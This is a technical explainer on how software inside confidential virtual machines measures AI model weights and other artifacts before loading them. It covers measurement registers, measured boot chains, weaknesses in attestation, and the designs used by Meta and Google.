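# How software inside a confidential virtual machine measures AI models before loading them, and when its measurements can be trusted

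## What a measuring agent does and what its report can prove

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and protects from the host. The host is everything outside the VM, including the hypervisor that starts and schedules it, the disks, the network, and the people who operate them. Its designers assume the host is hostile. AMD sells the technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software the VM started with, which a remote user can check before sending data. Some companies that serve AI models now use these statements to show customers which model produces the replies.

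### Why the launch signature misses the model

A client of an AI service sends text, gets text back, and must trust the provider about which model produced it. The provider has a motive to substitute a model that needs less memory and computation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B but runs the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B, or a copy of the large model with its weights stored at lower numerical precision. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an endpoint that has a fixed probability of answering each request with a substitute model. It treats a small probability as the hard case, because the provider saves money while most replies still come from the advertised model.

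Clients can check for model substitution from outside by running statistical tests on the replies. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a change of base model 78% of the time and an honest change in sampling temperature 8% of the time. Such tests are useful against a provider that regularly substitutes models, but they can't tie a given reply to one particular file of weights.

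Attestation uses digests to identify data exactly. A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a digest, a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, 48 bytes for SHA-384). Changing one bit of a file changes its digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The launch measurement is the digest of the confidential VM's initial contents, which the processor computes before the VM runs. Intel (2025) describes the procedure in its specification of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs on the processor. As the host adds pages of memory to the new VM, the module updates a SHA-384 digest with the address of each page and with page contents in 256-byte chunks. A final command completes the digest, after which the host can't add more pages this way.

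The inference server normally reads model weights from disk after the VM has booted, but "attestation measures launch state, not runtime state," according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from confidential VMs. The weights are large (Kimi K2, which Tinfoil packaged, takes up 554 GB), and Tinfoil prefers to use one VM image for many models. Other files that determine what the AI system does, such as adapters, the tokenizer, the prompt template and the configuration, also normally load after boot. These files, the weights and the code are all artifacts. The gap also exists outside AI. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026), the most basic attestations in deployment mainly cover the hardware and firmware, and tenants often get little or no view of the code that runs inside the VM.

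So a program inside the VM, called the measuring agent, has to measure the artifacts, as the processor measured the initial contents. To measure an artifact, the agent reads it, computes its digest, and records the digest in a place that the signed statement covers. The loader, which is the code that reads the artifact's bytes into memory for use, may be the same program. In an example from Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source inference server computes the digest of the weights it loads and puts that digest into the evidence. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes a base model and its adapter once, at startup, and reuses the digest for all later inferences.

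### Registers, logs and reports

The usual place for such a digest is a measurement register, which software can read and extend but cannot set to a value of its choice. TDX has four for use at run time. A TPM (trusted platform module, a security chip or a software imitation of one) has a larger set that works the same way. Each starts at zero. When a program submits a digest, the hardware or the TPM computes

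new = H(old || digest)

where H is the hash function and || means that the two strings are joined end to end.

A toy version shows what this does. Let registers and digests be two-digit numbers, and let H be the remainder after division by 97. Two programs submit the digests 12 and 35, in either order:

| Order | After the first entry | After the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12, then 35 | 0012 leaves 12 | 1235 leaves 71 |
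| 35, then 12 | 0035 leaves 35 | 3512 leaves 20 |

The same two entries give 71 or 20, depending on their order. Suppose the register stands at 71 and somebody wants to hide the entry 12 by making the register read 35, as if 35 had been the only entry. No command deletes an entry, so they would have to extend the register again with a number that brings it to 35. In the toy example such a number is easy to find. Extending with 16 works, because 7116 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 35. With SHA-384, finding such a number would mean running the hash function backwards, and nobody knows how to do that. The register returns to zero only when the host builds the VM afresh.

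Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes a real case in which the firmware extends one TPM register three times at startup. One of the three entries is the digest of a short record that names the confidential-computing technology in use. That record differs by one byte between AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX machines, so the register's final value begins with 50597a27 on an SEV-SNP machine and 0cca9ec1 on a TDX machine.

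A reader can't tell from the register value alone what was measured, so the VM also keeps an event log, a readable list of the measurements. The party checking the log starts from zero, extends a simulated register with each digest in turn, and compares the result with the real register's value. If anyone alters, drops or reorders a digest in the log, the two values won't match, so the log can be stored in an ordinary file. The check covers only hashed data, so it won't detect a change to a label beside a digest, such as a file name, unless the program hashed the label too.

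The attestation report, or quote, is the signed statement that carries these measurements out of the machine. On TDX, software in the VM requests a report and supplies a value it chooses. The TDX module adds the launch measurement, the four registers and its own version, and the processor authenticates the report with a key that only the processor can use. A separate quoting program checks the result and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the chosen value commonly has two uses. It can include a fresh random number from the client, which rules out an old report, and the VM's public key, which shows the client that the encrypted connection ends inside this VM.

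According to Google Cloud, the AMD processor holds only the launch measurement, and later measurements go into a virtual TPM that Google's hypervisor manages. To have the hardware sign its digest, an agent on SEV-SNP can put the digest in the report field whose contents it can choose, one of the options Imamura lists.

The verifier checks the report against the digests it expects, which are called reference values. These terms come from the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which separates the verifier from the relying party, who acts on the verifier's verdict. For an AI service, the relying party is the client, and the same client software may well do both jobs.

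### What a digest in the report shows

A measurement register records whatever digest a program submits and never receives the artifact itself. Intel's extend command takes a register number and a value. On Linux, a program extends a TDX register by writing exactly 48 bytes to a special file. Those bytes may be the digest of weights the program has just read, a digest copied from a web page, or noise, and the register updates in the same way each time. Anybody can download a public model's files and compute the right digest, so a dishonest program can submit it without holding the genuine weights. The report's free field has the same weakness, because the processor signs the value without checking where it came from.

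Suppose a client receives a valid report whose log contains *d*, the digest of the model it is paying for. The hardware evidence supports only the claim that some program in the VM submitted *d*. The client needs four more premises to conclude that the VM loaded the model with that digest.

1. The agent is the expected code. A different program could submit *d* as a constant and hash nothing.
2. The agent ran unaltered. The right program can still misbehave if something changes its memory, its libraries or its settings before or during the run.
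3. The agent hashed the bytes that were used. If it hashed one copy of the weights and the loader read another, *d* is a true digest of the wrong thing.
4. Nobody else wrote the entry. Any other program in the VM with the privilege to extend the register could have submitted *d* itself.

The hardware supports the first premise only through the boot chain, in which each stage of startup measures the next until one of them measures the agent. For the other three premises, the client depends on what the measured software does and what it allows other programs to do. Imamura says explicitly that the verifier trusts the weight digest because it trusts the server code that computed it. More generally, under the IETF standard, a verifier may appraise an application on the assumption that what the lower layers report about it is true.

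The argument isn't circular, because the processor produces the launch measurement without relying on any software inside the VM to report truthfully. But the conclusion holds only if all four premises are true, and a verifier that only compares *d* with its reference value has tested none of them. A report can therefore show the expected digest even when the client is getting answers from different weights.

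When *Trusted Model Environment* attaches the startup digest to an inference made a week later, the client must also assume that the weights in memory have not changed since startup.

### Who might cause a false digest

Confidential VMs are built to resist a malicious host. In the threat model of Thijsman and colleagues, the host controls the hypervisor, the operating system beneath the VM and the network. It can try to start the VM with an altered boot chain, replay or suppress messages, and pause the VM at any time, but it can't read or change the VM's protected memory. The disk lacks this protection. TDX in its base form has no special mechanism for trusted input and output, and Intel leaves software in the VM to use cryptography to protect data passing to and from devices, including model weights on a disk. Tinfoil's threat model includes a hypervisor that changes the disk after somebody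 has checked a signature on the files, in which case the bytes the agent hashed might differ from the bytes that were used.

A remote attacker can break into a confidential VM through a flaw in the running server, without controlling the host. *RealmEye* (2026), which deals with Arm's version of confidential VMs, points out that the hardware protects the VM only from outside, while the VM itself runs a full operating system and network services. An attacker who gets in through one of those services can tamper with inference results and install a rootkit, software that hides the intrusion. The launch measurement won't show any of this because the processor finalized it before the server started. The digests already in the registers don't change either, so the report after a break-in can look the same as the report before it.

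An insider is somebody with legitimate access at the cloud company or the AI provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists insiders among the ways an attacker may gain control of everything outside the VM. It also warns that a compromised workstation or build system can insert malicious code into the image before launch. An insider at the provider with access to either could do the same. Even an honest provider may then publish reference values for the corrupted image, and the measurements would match them.

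The last adversary is the AI provider itself, which makes the problem harder than ordinary cloud security. A bank that rents a confidential VM chooses the software, builds the image and computes the reference values itself, and it worries about the host. The client of an AI service relies on the provider to build the image, write or pick the measuring agent, and announce which digests to expect, even though the provider would save money by serving a cheaper model. Encrypting memory doesn't protect the client from a provider that decides what goes into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that one party's sole control of the build is enough to break the assurance for the others.

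Imamura's threat model covers this case. Its adversary is a malicious developer who may give the verifier forged or outdated reference values, or certificates that belong to different code. If the program is closed source, a client with only the developer's digest can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* makes the same point about attestation in general. Attestation proves which code runs but not that the code is harmless, and a measurement identifies known-good code only when it can be traced to audited source that others can rebuild to the same bytes. Thijsman and colleagues require that their own attestation agent be open source or that all the parties have it audited.

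A provider that runs its own machines can also physically tamper with them. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts the signing keys of current platforms by tapping the memory bus with equipment that costs under a thousand dollars. Anyone who holds such a key can forge a report containing any digest, however carefully the agent is designed. Imamura therefore recommends that a host with no stake in the outcome, such as a large cloud company, run the auditing machines in *Attestable Audit*.

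The weights don't have to be public for this to work. In Imamura's example the server is open and the weights are proprietary, and Tinfoil supports the same arrangement for private models. A client of such a service can't match the digest to any file it has seen, but it can tell whether the provider has changed the model since last week, as long as the client, or somebody it trusts, has been able to read the agent's code.

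## How each boot stage vouches for the next, up to the agent

The launch measurement doesn't usually include the measuring agent, which starts from a disk after a kernel has loaded. Measuring the whole disk at launch would cover the agent, but *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* cites a study of AMD's technology that found prohibitively long boot times even for a moderately large initial memory. Confidential VMs therefore use measured boot, in which the launch measurement covers a small first stage and each stage measures the next.

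### The argument from one stage to the next

Stage 0 is the processor, and the last stage is the measuring agent. If a verifier knows that stage *n* is the code it expects, and that code computes and records the digest of stage *n* + 1 before handing over control, then the recorded digest belongs to the code that ran next. If the digest matches the reference value, the verifier knows stage *n* + 1 as well, and it can repeat the step until it reaches the agent. The verifier trusts the processor at the start of this chain on the manufacturer's word. The process identifies the code at each stage but does not show that the code is sound.

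Suppose a malicious host swaps the kernel. The boot loader, which runs just before the kernel, is still genuine, so it records the swapped kernel's digest before starting that kernel. The swapped kernel can then start a false agent and record the genuine agent's digest, but it can't remove its own digest, because a measurement register can only be extended. A verifier that checks every entry will therefore find the wrong kernel. Checking only the agent's entry would miss the swap, because entries recorded after the first bad stage can't be trusted.

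The step from one stage to the next holds only under three conditions, which concern timing, coverage and correctness.

Each boot stage must record the next stage's digest before running it, because a program that runs first and reports on itself afterwards can report a false digest. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) states this rule for firmware, boot loaders and kernels. It also distinguishes measured boot, which records each digest and continues, from secure boot, which checks each stage's signature and halts if a check fails.

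The digest must also cover everything that affects the next stage's behaviour, including its settings. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for building software inside confidential VMs, gives the example of the kernel command line, a line of text that the kernel receives at startup. This text can change security features, alter how disks mount, or name a different first program to run, all without changing the kernel's file. If the measurements left out the command line, the host could change any of these settings unnoticed.

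Finally, the measuring code must be correct. A stage that hashes only half a file, or carries on after a failed comparison, can match its own reference value and still let the wrong successor through. Even well-known software may not measure what people expect. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, logged every command a VM sent to a software TPM. They tested versions 245 to 258 of systemd, the first program that most major Linux distributions start, with 1,000 boots per version in their main setup. In one Fedora setup, systemd recorded the key of the encrypted root disk only after they set a kernel parameter, so the kernel command line can determine whether a later measurement happens.

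Lacko and Švenda also point out that an unmeasured component causes no mismatch between the register and the event log, because it is missing from both. A verifier can detect the omission only if it has a list of the expected entries beforehand.

The IETF standard calls this layered attestation. An attesting environment collects claims about something else, its target environment. In the standard's example, a computer's read-only startup code measures the boot loader, which then becomes an attesting environment and measures the kernel. A layer normally doesn't make claims about itself, and the boot loader must have no way to alter what the startup code recorded about it. According to the standard, a TPM isn't an attesting environment on its own, because another component has to feed it values. For a weight digest, the attesting environment is therefore the agent together with the register,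 and an earlier stage must have measured the agent.

### The links from the processor to the agent

On AMD machines a separate security processor inside the CPU measures the virtual firmware, the first software the VM runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each page of memory that the host loads, the security processor computes

new = SHA-384(old || SHA-384(page contents) || address || page type || permissions)

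The launch measurement covers the initial state of the virtual CPU in the same way, and that state determines which instruction runs first. The host therefore can't move code, reorder pages or start execution somewhere else without changing the measurement. For a few special pages, the measurement includes the address but not the contents. One of them holds secret keys that differ at every launch. Another lists the processor's features as the hypervisor reports them, and the VM must check those values itself. If the firmware weren't measured, the host could supply its own version, which could load any kernel while recording the genuine kernel's digest.

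The firmware reads the boot loader from disk, records its digest in a measurement register and starts it. A common boot loader on Linux is GRUB, often preceded by a small program called shim. The boot loader chooses a kernel, measures it and its command line, and starts it. An unmeasured boot loader could start one kernel and record the digest of another. A malicious kernel could do even more harm, because it controls the memory of every ordinary program and could alter a genuine agent while it runs.

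Some VMs skip the boot loader, and the host passes the kernel straight to the firmware. On SEV-SNP the launch measurement typically covers only the firmware, so this shortcut would leave the kernel unmeasured. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of public cloud offerings, describe the fix, called measured direct boot:

1. Before launch, QEMU, the host program that runs the VM, hashes the kernel, the command line and the initial RAM disk, and writes the three digests into a table inside the firmware.
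2. The security processor measures the firmware, including the table.
3. When the VM starts, the firmware hashes the three items it has actually received and compares them with the table. It starts the kernel only if they match.

QEMU is part of the untrusted host, but if it puts false digests in the table, the launch measurement changes. A kernel that doesn't match the table never starts.

The initial RAM disk, or initrd, is a small temporary filesystem that loads into memory with the kernel. Its main job is to find and switch to the root filesystem, which holds the operating system and its programs. The stage that measures the kernel normally measures the initrd too. If it didn't, a false initrd could mount a different root filesystem under a genuine kernel.

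The initrd is the last stage that can check the root filesystem before anything on it runs. It can compare the filesystem's hash with an expected value, or turn on dm-verity, a kernel feature that checks every block read from a disk against a root hash fixed in advance. Many systems do neither. Scopelliti and colleagues grade attestation in levels. Their level 3 covers everything from the processor to the initrd, and level 4 adds the root filesystem. Processor makers support the levels that cover hardware and firmware, but levels 3 and 4 take extra work. At level 3, an attacker can replace any program on the root filesystem, including the agent.

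If a hash of the root filesystem covers the agent's file, the agent needs no separate measurement. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik, in *Unifying Confidential Attestation*, describe a shorter route, which the Confidential Containers project uses. It puts the agent in the initrd, which measured direct boot already covers, but this initrd then differs from the one Linux distributions ship. The kernel can also measure each program file as it loads, using Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). This can add hundreds of entries. Lacko and Švenda found these entries in a log separate from the main event log. Scopelliti and colleagues warn that IMA misses some components and that a file may change between measurement and use.

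### Meta's chain on AMD hardware

Private Processing is Meta's service for running AI features, such as message summaries, on WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026), the launch measurement covers the firmware, kernel, initrd and command line. The firmware is a cut-down version of stage0, from Google's Oak project, which Meta modified to receive the digests of the kernel, initrd and command line from QEMU. The initrd contains a SHA-256 hash of the root filesystem and checks the filesystem against it. The root filesystem contains the attestation agent, which assembles the evidence for clients, and the package loader, which measures containers and other files that arrive later.

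If an attacker changes one byte of the package loader, the hash of the root filesystem changes and the initrd's check fails. To pass the check, the attacker has to write the new hash into the initrd, which changes the launch measurement that a client compares with its expected value. The package loader has no register entry of its own and doesn't need one, because the 48-byte launch measurement commits to the whole chain.

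This design depends on the initrd halting when it finds a wrong hash. The processor completes the launch measurement before the initrd runs, so the measurement would look normal even if the initrd found a wrong hash and carried on. In a chain that records each stage in a register, the verifier would at least see the wrong digest. Here, somebody has to read the initrd's code to confirm that it halts. Meta says it will release its binaries to eligible researchers for inspection.

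### Google Cloud's chain on Intel hardware

Intel calls the launch measurement MRTD and the four run-time registers RTMR[0] to RTMR[3]. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what goes into each. The TDX module measures Google's virtual firmware into MRTD while the host builds the VM. The running firmware then records its own configuration in RTMR[0] and the boot loader in RTMR[1]. The kernel and its command line go into RTMR[2], and RTMR[3] is free for software in the running VM. Google's list doesn't mention the initrd. *Secure Bootloader for Confidential Computing*, an Intel presentation by Yao and Lu, includes it among the objects that GRUB measures, so a verifier should look for it in the event log.

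Nothing on Google's list covers the root filesystem, so this chain does not extend to an agent installed there. A customer can extend it by putting the filesystem's dm-verity root hash on the kernel command line, which RTMR[2] covers, provided that the measured initrd enforces the hash. Tinfoil similarly uses the command line to fix the digest of its configuration file.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the Intel arrangement as "rooting all measurements in hardware," which is accurate for storage because the hypervisor can't write to the registers. But software supplies the values, and Google's firmware makes the first entries. Eisoldt and colleagues note that this firmware is closed source, so customers can't rebuild it and reproduce its measurement. They conclude that customers must trust Google even on TDX.

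Google publishes signed reference values for its firmware. The MRTD value varies with the VM's configuration, such as its amount of memory. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* also explains how to download the firmware file that matches a given digest. A customer can use these to confirm that the VM started with firmware Google released, rather than a special version Google quietly gave that VM. The customer would have to reverse-engineer the binary to find out what the firmware does.

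### A virtual TPM that the cloud provider runs

On Google's SEV-SNP machines, the launch measurement covers the firmware and the initial state of each virtual CPU, and the virtual TPM stores digests from later boot stages in registers called PCRs. PCR 4 covers the boot loader, PCR 8 covers GRUB's commands and the kernel command line, and PCR 9 covers the files GRUB reads. Google Cloud describes these measurements as "software-attested instead of hardware." PCR 0 holds a firmware version number rather than a digest of the firmware file, so that routine firmware changes don't break customers' checks. A client that checks only the virtual TPM therefore can't tell exactly which firmware ran.

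The larger problem is that the virtual TPM runs outside the confidential VM, under Google's hypervisor, so neither the VM's memory encryption nor the AMD chip protects its registers. Suppose an attacker who controls the hypervisor, and therefore the virtual TPM, boots a VM with an altered kernel. The genuine boot loader submits the altered kernel's digest, but the virtual TPM discards it, extends the register with the genuine kernel's digest, and later signs the result. The altered kernel edits the event log to match. The client then sees a valid signature, a log that reproduces the register values, and all the expected digests. AMD's launch measurement is also correct, because the firmware is unchanged. This attack fails on TDX because the boot loader sends the digest to the TDX module, where the hypervisor can't change it.

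A client that accepts these PCR values therefore trusts the provider's hypervisor and the people who can change it, even though confidential VMs are designed to make that trust unnecessary. The signature does not independently verify the values. On machines with plain AMD SEV, an older technology whose only source of evidence is the virtual TPM, Google's certificate authority certifies the signing key, and the host installs the certificate. Google Cloud acknowledges that it controls both the firmware and the virtual TPM.

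A virtual TPM can also run inside the confidential VM, where memory encryption protects it from the host. Microsoft's Azure did this in a layer beneath the guest operating system. When Eisoldt and colleagues studied it, the layer was closed source, so customers still had to trust Microsoft's code. On AMD hardware, the virtual TPM can instead run as a separate module at the VM's highest privilege level, out of the guest kernel's reach. Its registers are still software, but the processor's launch measurement can cover that software. Scopelliti and colleagues explain that the hardware report must also contain a digest of the module's key, so that a verifier can tie the TPM's signature to this VM. If the module's source is public and others can rebuild it, the client no longer has to rely on the provider's claims about the code.

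The table compares the three chains. The third column describes Google's SEV-SNP machines with the virtual TPM outside the VM.

| Link | Meta, SEV-SNP | Google Cloud, TDX | Google Cloud, SEV-SNP with virtual TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Security processor, in the launch measurement | TDX module, in MRTD | Security processor, in the launch measurement |
| Boot loader | None listed | Firmware, in RTMR[1] | Firmware, in PCR 4 |
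| Kernel and command line | In the launch measurement | Boot loader, in RTMR[2] | Boot loader, in PCRs 8 and 9 |
| Initrd | In the launch measurement | Boot loader, in RTMR[2] | Boot loader, in PCR 9 |
| Root filesystem | Initrd checks it against a stored hash | No standard entry | No standard entry |
| Measuring agent | Part of the root filesystem | No standard entry; RTMR[3] is available | PCR 10, if IMA is on |
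| Who can falsify a recorded boot digest | Nobody outside the processor | Google's firmware, for the entries it makes | Google's firmware and hypervisor |

Eisoldt and colleagues compared five offerings from Microsoft, Amazon and Google and found none that let a customer verify every component without trusting the provider. Only Amazon provided open-source firmware that customers could rebuild. But its launch measurement covered only the firmware, and its virtual TPM ran outside the VM. A closed-source Amazon tool also modified each disk image before launch, and customers couldn't export the result, so they couldn't compute a reference value for the operating system they were running.

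### Agents that no earlier stage measured

The most common failure doesn't require an attack on the boot chain. Suppose a provider boots a TDX machine from an ordinary Linux image with a writable root disk, installs a measuring agent with the package manager, and starts it. The agent hashes the model weights and extends RTMR[3] with the result. A month later the provider replaces the agent with a program that submits the same hard-coded digest without hashing anything. MRTD and the first three RTMRs don't change, because the firmware, boot loader, kernel and command line are the same. RTMR[3] doesn't change either, because it is extended with the same digest. A client comparing reports from before and after the replacement finds identical measurements, although the second report gives no information about the weights.

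Normal server administration routinely creates this gap. Startup scripts download the newest version of a program, and automatic updates replace files. If the disk has no integrity protection, a hostile host can also edit the agent's file while the VM is off, without the provider's help. Encrypting the disk with a key that only the VM can obtain makes this much harder for the host, but a provider who administers the VM can still change the file.

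The agent has to be measured by a stage that an earlier stage has already measured, because a false agent trusted to hash its own file could submit the genuine agent's digest. For example, a script in the measured initrd could hash the agent, record the digest in RTMR[3] and only then start the agent. The verifier could then compare that entry with a reference value.

Writable storage is acceptable if the measured software treats it only as data. Tinfoil mounts its system image read-only and offers customers encrypted writable volumes. It leaves these volumes out of the measurement, reasoning that they hold data and not code. That reasoning fails if a measured program runs a file from such a volume or takes its settings from one.

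Meta avoids updating a running VM. It releases a new base image about once a week, and for each release it starts new VMs, moves traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. Application containers load once, at boot, and loading a different version requires a reset. Administrators can't log in to production VMs, so they have no ordinary way to install a replacement agent. As a result, even a one-line fix to the agent requires a new image, a new reference value and a restart, after which the VM has to load its model weights again.

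## What the agent does between receiving an artifact and letting it run

A sound boot chain lets the verifier identify the measuring agent. The agent then handles files that no boot stage has measured, such as a container image from a repository or model weights on a disk that the host controls. It must treat each file as hostile until it has recorded the file's digest.

### The measure-before-use procedure

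For each artifact, the agent follows these steps:

1. Receive the artifact as plain bytes, without opening, unpacking or interpreting it.
2. Copy the bytes to a place where the host can't change them, such as the VM's protected memory.
3. Hash the copy.
4. Record the digest where the attestation report will cover it, for example by extending a measurement register.
5. Compare the digest with the policy, if there is one.
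6. Start or parse the artifact, using the copy from step 2.
7. If any step fails, stop without using the artifact.

The agent has to copy the artifact before hashing it. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and the loader later reads the same file, the host can supply genuine bytes to be hashed and different bytes to the loader, a flaw known as a double read.

The agent records the artifact's full digest in the register before the policy check, so a bug in the check can't hide the digest from a verifier. Suppose the agent mistakenly compares only the first eight hexadecimal characters of two digests. An attacker can find altered weights whose digest passes this check in about four billion attempts, which is feasible. But a verifier that compares the full digest in the register will see the mismatch.

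If the agent records each artifact before letting it run, every artifact in use has an entry in the log. The log may also list artifacts that never ran, because the agent can record an artifact and then refuse it.

To record a digest, the agent must update both the event log and the register, and a verifier may request a report between the two updates. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* explains that when the Linux kernel measures files, it adds the log entry before extending the register, so the log can contain an extra entry but never lacks one. A verifier can replay such a log up to the point where it matches the register. If the kernel extended the register first, the register could include a digest that the log lacked, and the verifier could not work out the missing entry.

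The rule about stopping is easy to break, because continuing keeps the service available. If the command that extends the register returns an error and the agent only prints a warning, the artifact runs without an entry, and the report looks like one from a VM that never loaded the artifact.

### Artifacts that can run code as they load

Files in some model formats are programs. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call any function, including one that runs a shell command. A model repository may also include Python code for an unusual architecture, and the loading library runs that code if the user allows it.

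Suppose an agent loads a pickle file and measures it afterwards in the same process. The file's instructions replace the process's hash function with one that always returns *d*, the digest of the genuine weights. The agent calls the hash function, gets *d*, and extends the register with it. Because the agent was genuine when it started and *d* is the digest of the genuine weights, the report matches every reference value.

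If the server measures first, the register contains the malicious file's own digest, *e*, before any of the file's instructions run. The file can still take over the process and submit *d* as well, but it can't remove *e*, which a verifier will find when replaying the log.

Boot loaders have had the same problem. In the BootHole attack, a modified configuration file corrupts GRUB's memory during parsing, which lets the attacker run code. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, early boot components in that system must measure any user-controlled data before processing it. A BootHole attack there would leave an unexpected digest for the configuration file, so attestation would fail.

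Meta reduces the risk by loading weights in the safetensors format, which stores arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, but no code. Any parser can still have memory bugs, so the agent should hash these files before parsing them too. Mounting a disk image also parses the attacker's data, so an agent that receives weights this way should have integrity protection in place before it mounts the image. Google Cloud cites Sequoia, a past flaw in Linux's filesystem code, as a reason to turn off automatic mounting and to protect the integrity of disks block by block.

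If the agent starts one artifact before measuring another, the running artifact may tamper with the agent before the second measurement. To prevent this, the agent can measure every artifact before starting any, or isolate the ones it starts. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system that runs safety benchmarks on a confidential model. The system puts the model and the benchmark code in a sandbox so that malicious code in either can't invalidate earlier measurements.

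In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a script hashes the inputs and output of each inference only after the inference finishes. These hashes are reliable as long as no input can take control of the measuring software. An input that exploited a bug in the server might control what the script hashed.

### Recording agents and enforcing agents

A recording agent accepts any artifact and reports its digest. An enforcing agent rejects any artifact whose digest doesn't match an expected one. An earlier stage must have measured the expected digest, because otherwise the host could supply false weights and a file listing their digest as the expected one, and the comparison would succeed.

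With a recording agent, the verifier learns which artifacts the agent measured and decides whether to accept them. The provider can introduce a new model without changing the VM image, although every verifier then needs a new reference value. Nothing inside the VM stops a wrong model from running, so a client that skips the check has no protection against one.

Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems that runs containers in confidential VMs, takes the enforcing approach. Software in the VM hashes the policy it has received, compares the result with a value in the VM's attestation report, and aborts if they differ. The policy lists the digests of the container images that may run, along with the permitted environment variables, mount points and calls from the host. A verifier that can match the hash to a known policy can identify every image that could have started, even without an event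 log.

With an enforcing agent, the verifier therefore knows that only artifacts the policy allows could have loaded. If the policy allows only one set of weights, the verifier can identify the model. If it allowed both Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Llama-3.1-70B, the provider could substitute one for the other undetected, unless the agent also recorded which one it loaded. Enforcement reduces flexibility because each new model needs a new policy, which changes the measured value and usually means restarting the VM.

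Signatures make updates easier. The policy contains a public key, and any artifact whose signature verifies against that key passes. Google explains in a tutorial on signed containers that with digests, data owners have to update their policies each time they authorize a new image. But a signature shows only who approved the artifact. That may be enough if an independent auditor holds the private key, but if the AI provider holds it, the provider can sign the cheaper model instead of the advertised one.

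### Google's Confidential Space launcher

Confidential Space is a Google Cloud service that runs one container in a confidential VM for parties that don't trust each other. A workload author writes the container, an operator starts the VM, and data owners release their data or decryption keys only to a container they have approved. Its measuring agent, the launcher, is a recording agent.

The launcher's program file is on a read-only partition that dm-verity protects. The boot measurements also cover the dm-verity settings of the root filesystem, which Google's standard boot chain leaves out. After boot, the launcher does the following:

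1. It reads its configuration from the metadata server, a service through which the operator passes settings to the VM. The configuration includes the address of the container image.
2. It downloads the image over an encrypted connection to a writable partition. The VM encrypts this partition and protects its integrity, using keys that it creates afresh at each boot.
3. It measures the image and its configuration into a register.
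4. It starts the container, and when the container finishes, the launcher exits.

On AMD machines the register is PCR 13 of the virtual TPM, according to Google Cloud, so a client has to trust Google's hypervisor for these entries. On Intel machines the measurements go into TDX's own registers. A verification service then checks the signed register values, replays the event log and issues a signed token listing what it found. Google runs one such service, and Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* announced support for Intel's service in May 2026.

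The launcher will run any image the operator points it at. A substituted image shows up in the token, so a data owner's policy can block the release of a key. This protects a company that keeps its model weights encrypted, because the substituted image can't decrypt them without the key. A client sending prompts is protected only if its software checks the token first.

The launcher measures the container but not the files that the container fetches later. The image digest covers weights stored inside the image, but if the container downloads them after it starts, its own code has to measure them and becomes the next measuring agent. That code can include the resulting digest in an attestation token. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, a program can request a token containing up to six values of its choice, each between 8 and 88 bytes long, which is enough for a 64-byte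 SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Confidential Space on Intel TDX in May 2025. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) describes 34 person-days of work. The reviewers read the source code of launcher version 0.3.2 and tested it in a running VM. They also examined the VM's configuration and its exchanges with Google's and Intel's verification services, and drew up a threat model. The review did not cover TDX itself.

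They found no major vulnerability. They rated seven findings as low risk and five as informational, and no finding describes the launcher recording a wrong digest or starting a container before measuring it. Most concern how far an attacker could get after breaking in:

- The launcher ran as root with every Linux privilege and no filter on its system calls.
- AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can do, was active but had no rules to apply.
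- The production image still contained Python, SSH and other tools that an intruder could use to send data out.
- The launcher ignored errors while shutting down, so it could exit without having deleted the container.

The testers also built a container that leaked its attestation token from a production VM. They then used an outside computer to exchange the token for valid Google Cloud credentials. A token therefore doesn't prove that whoever holds it is the VM.

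One of the issues rated low looks more serious for an AI service. User accounts in the container are the same as those in the VM, so an attacker who becomes root in the container and then escapes is root in the whole VM. Pey and colleagues reasoned that an escape gains the attacker little, because the container already has access to all the confidential data. But that reasoning covers only secrecy. A client checking which model is answering also depends on the launcher and the registers, and an attacker with root access to the VM could alter the running launcher or submit new digests.

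The review is also becoming outdated. Google Cloud lists ten newer images dated between September 2025 and June 2026, and support for Nvidia's H100 GPU became generally available only in April 2026.

### Meta's package loader and attestation agent

In Meta's Private Processing, a package loader inside the VM rejects bad artifacts. The launch measurement covers the root filesystem, which contains a manifest listing each package's name, version and expected digest. Before the VM starts, the host puts the packages in a shared folder. Each package comes with its own manifest and a transparency proof, a statement signed by Cloudflare that Meta has entered the package's digest in an append-only log. The loader copies the package into the VM, measures it, and starts it only if the digest matches the manifest and the proof.

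Meta's description doesn't make clear whether the root filesystem contains the exact digest of every package. If it did, a new container version would require a new base image, yet Meta says that different versions of a container can run on the same base image. For those packages, the loader presumably relies on the transparency proof and accepts any digest that Meta has logged for that kind of package and has not revoked or allowed to expire. This looser rule would suit Meta's release schedule, since Meta updates the base image weekly but the models only occasionally.

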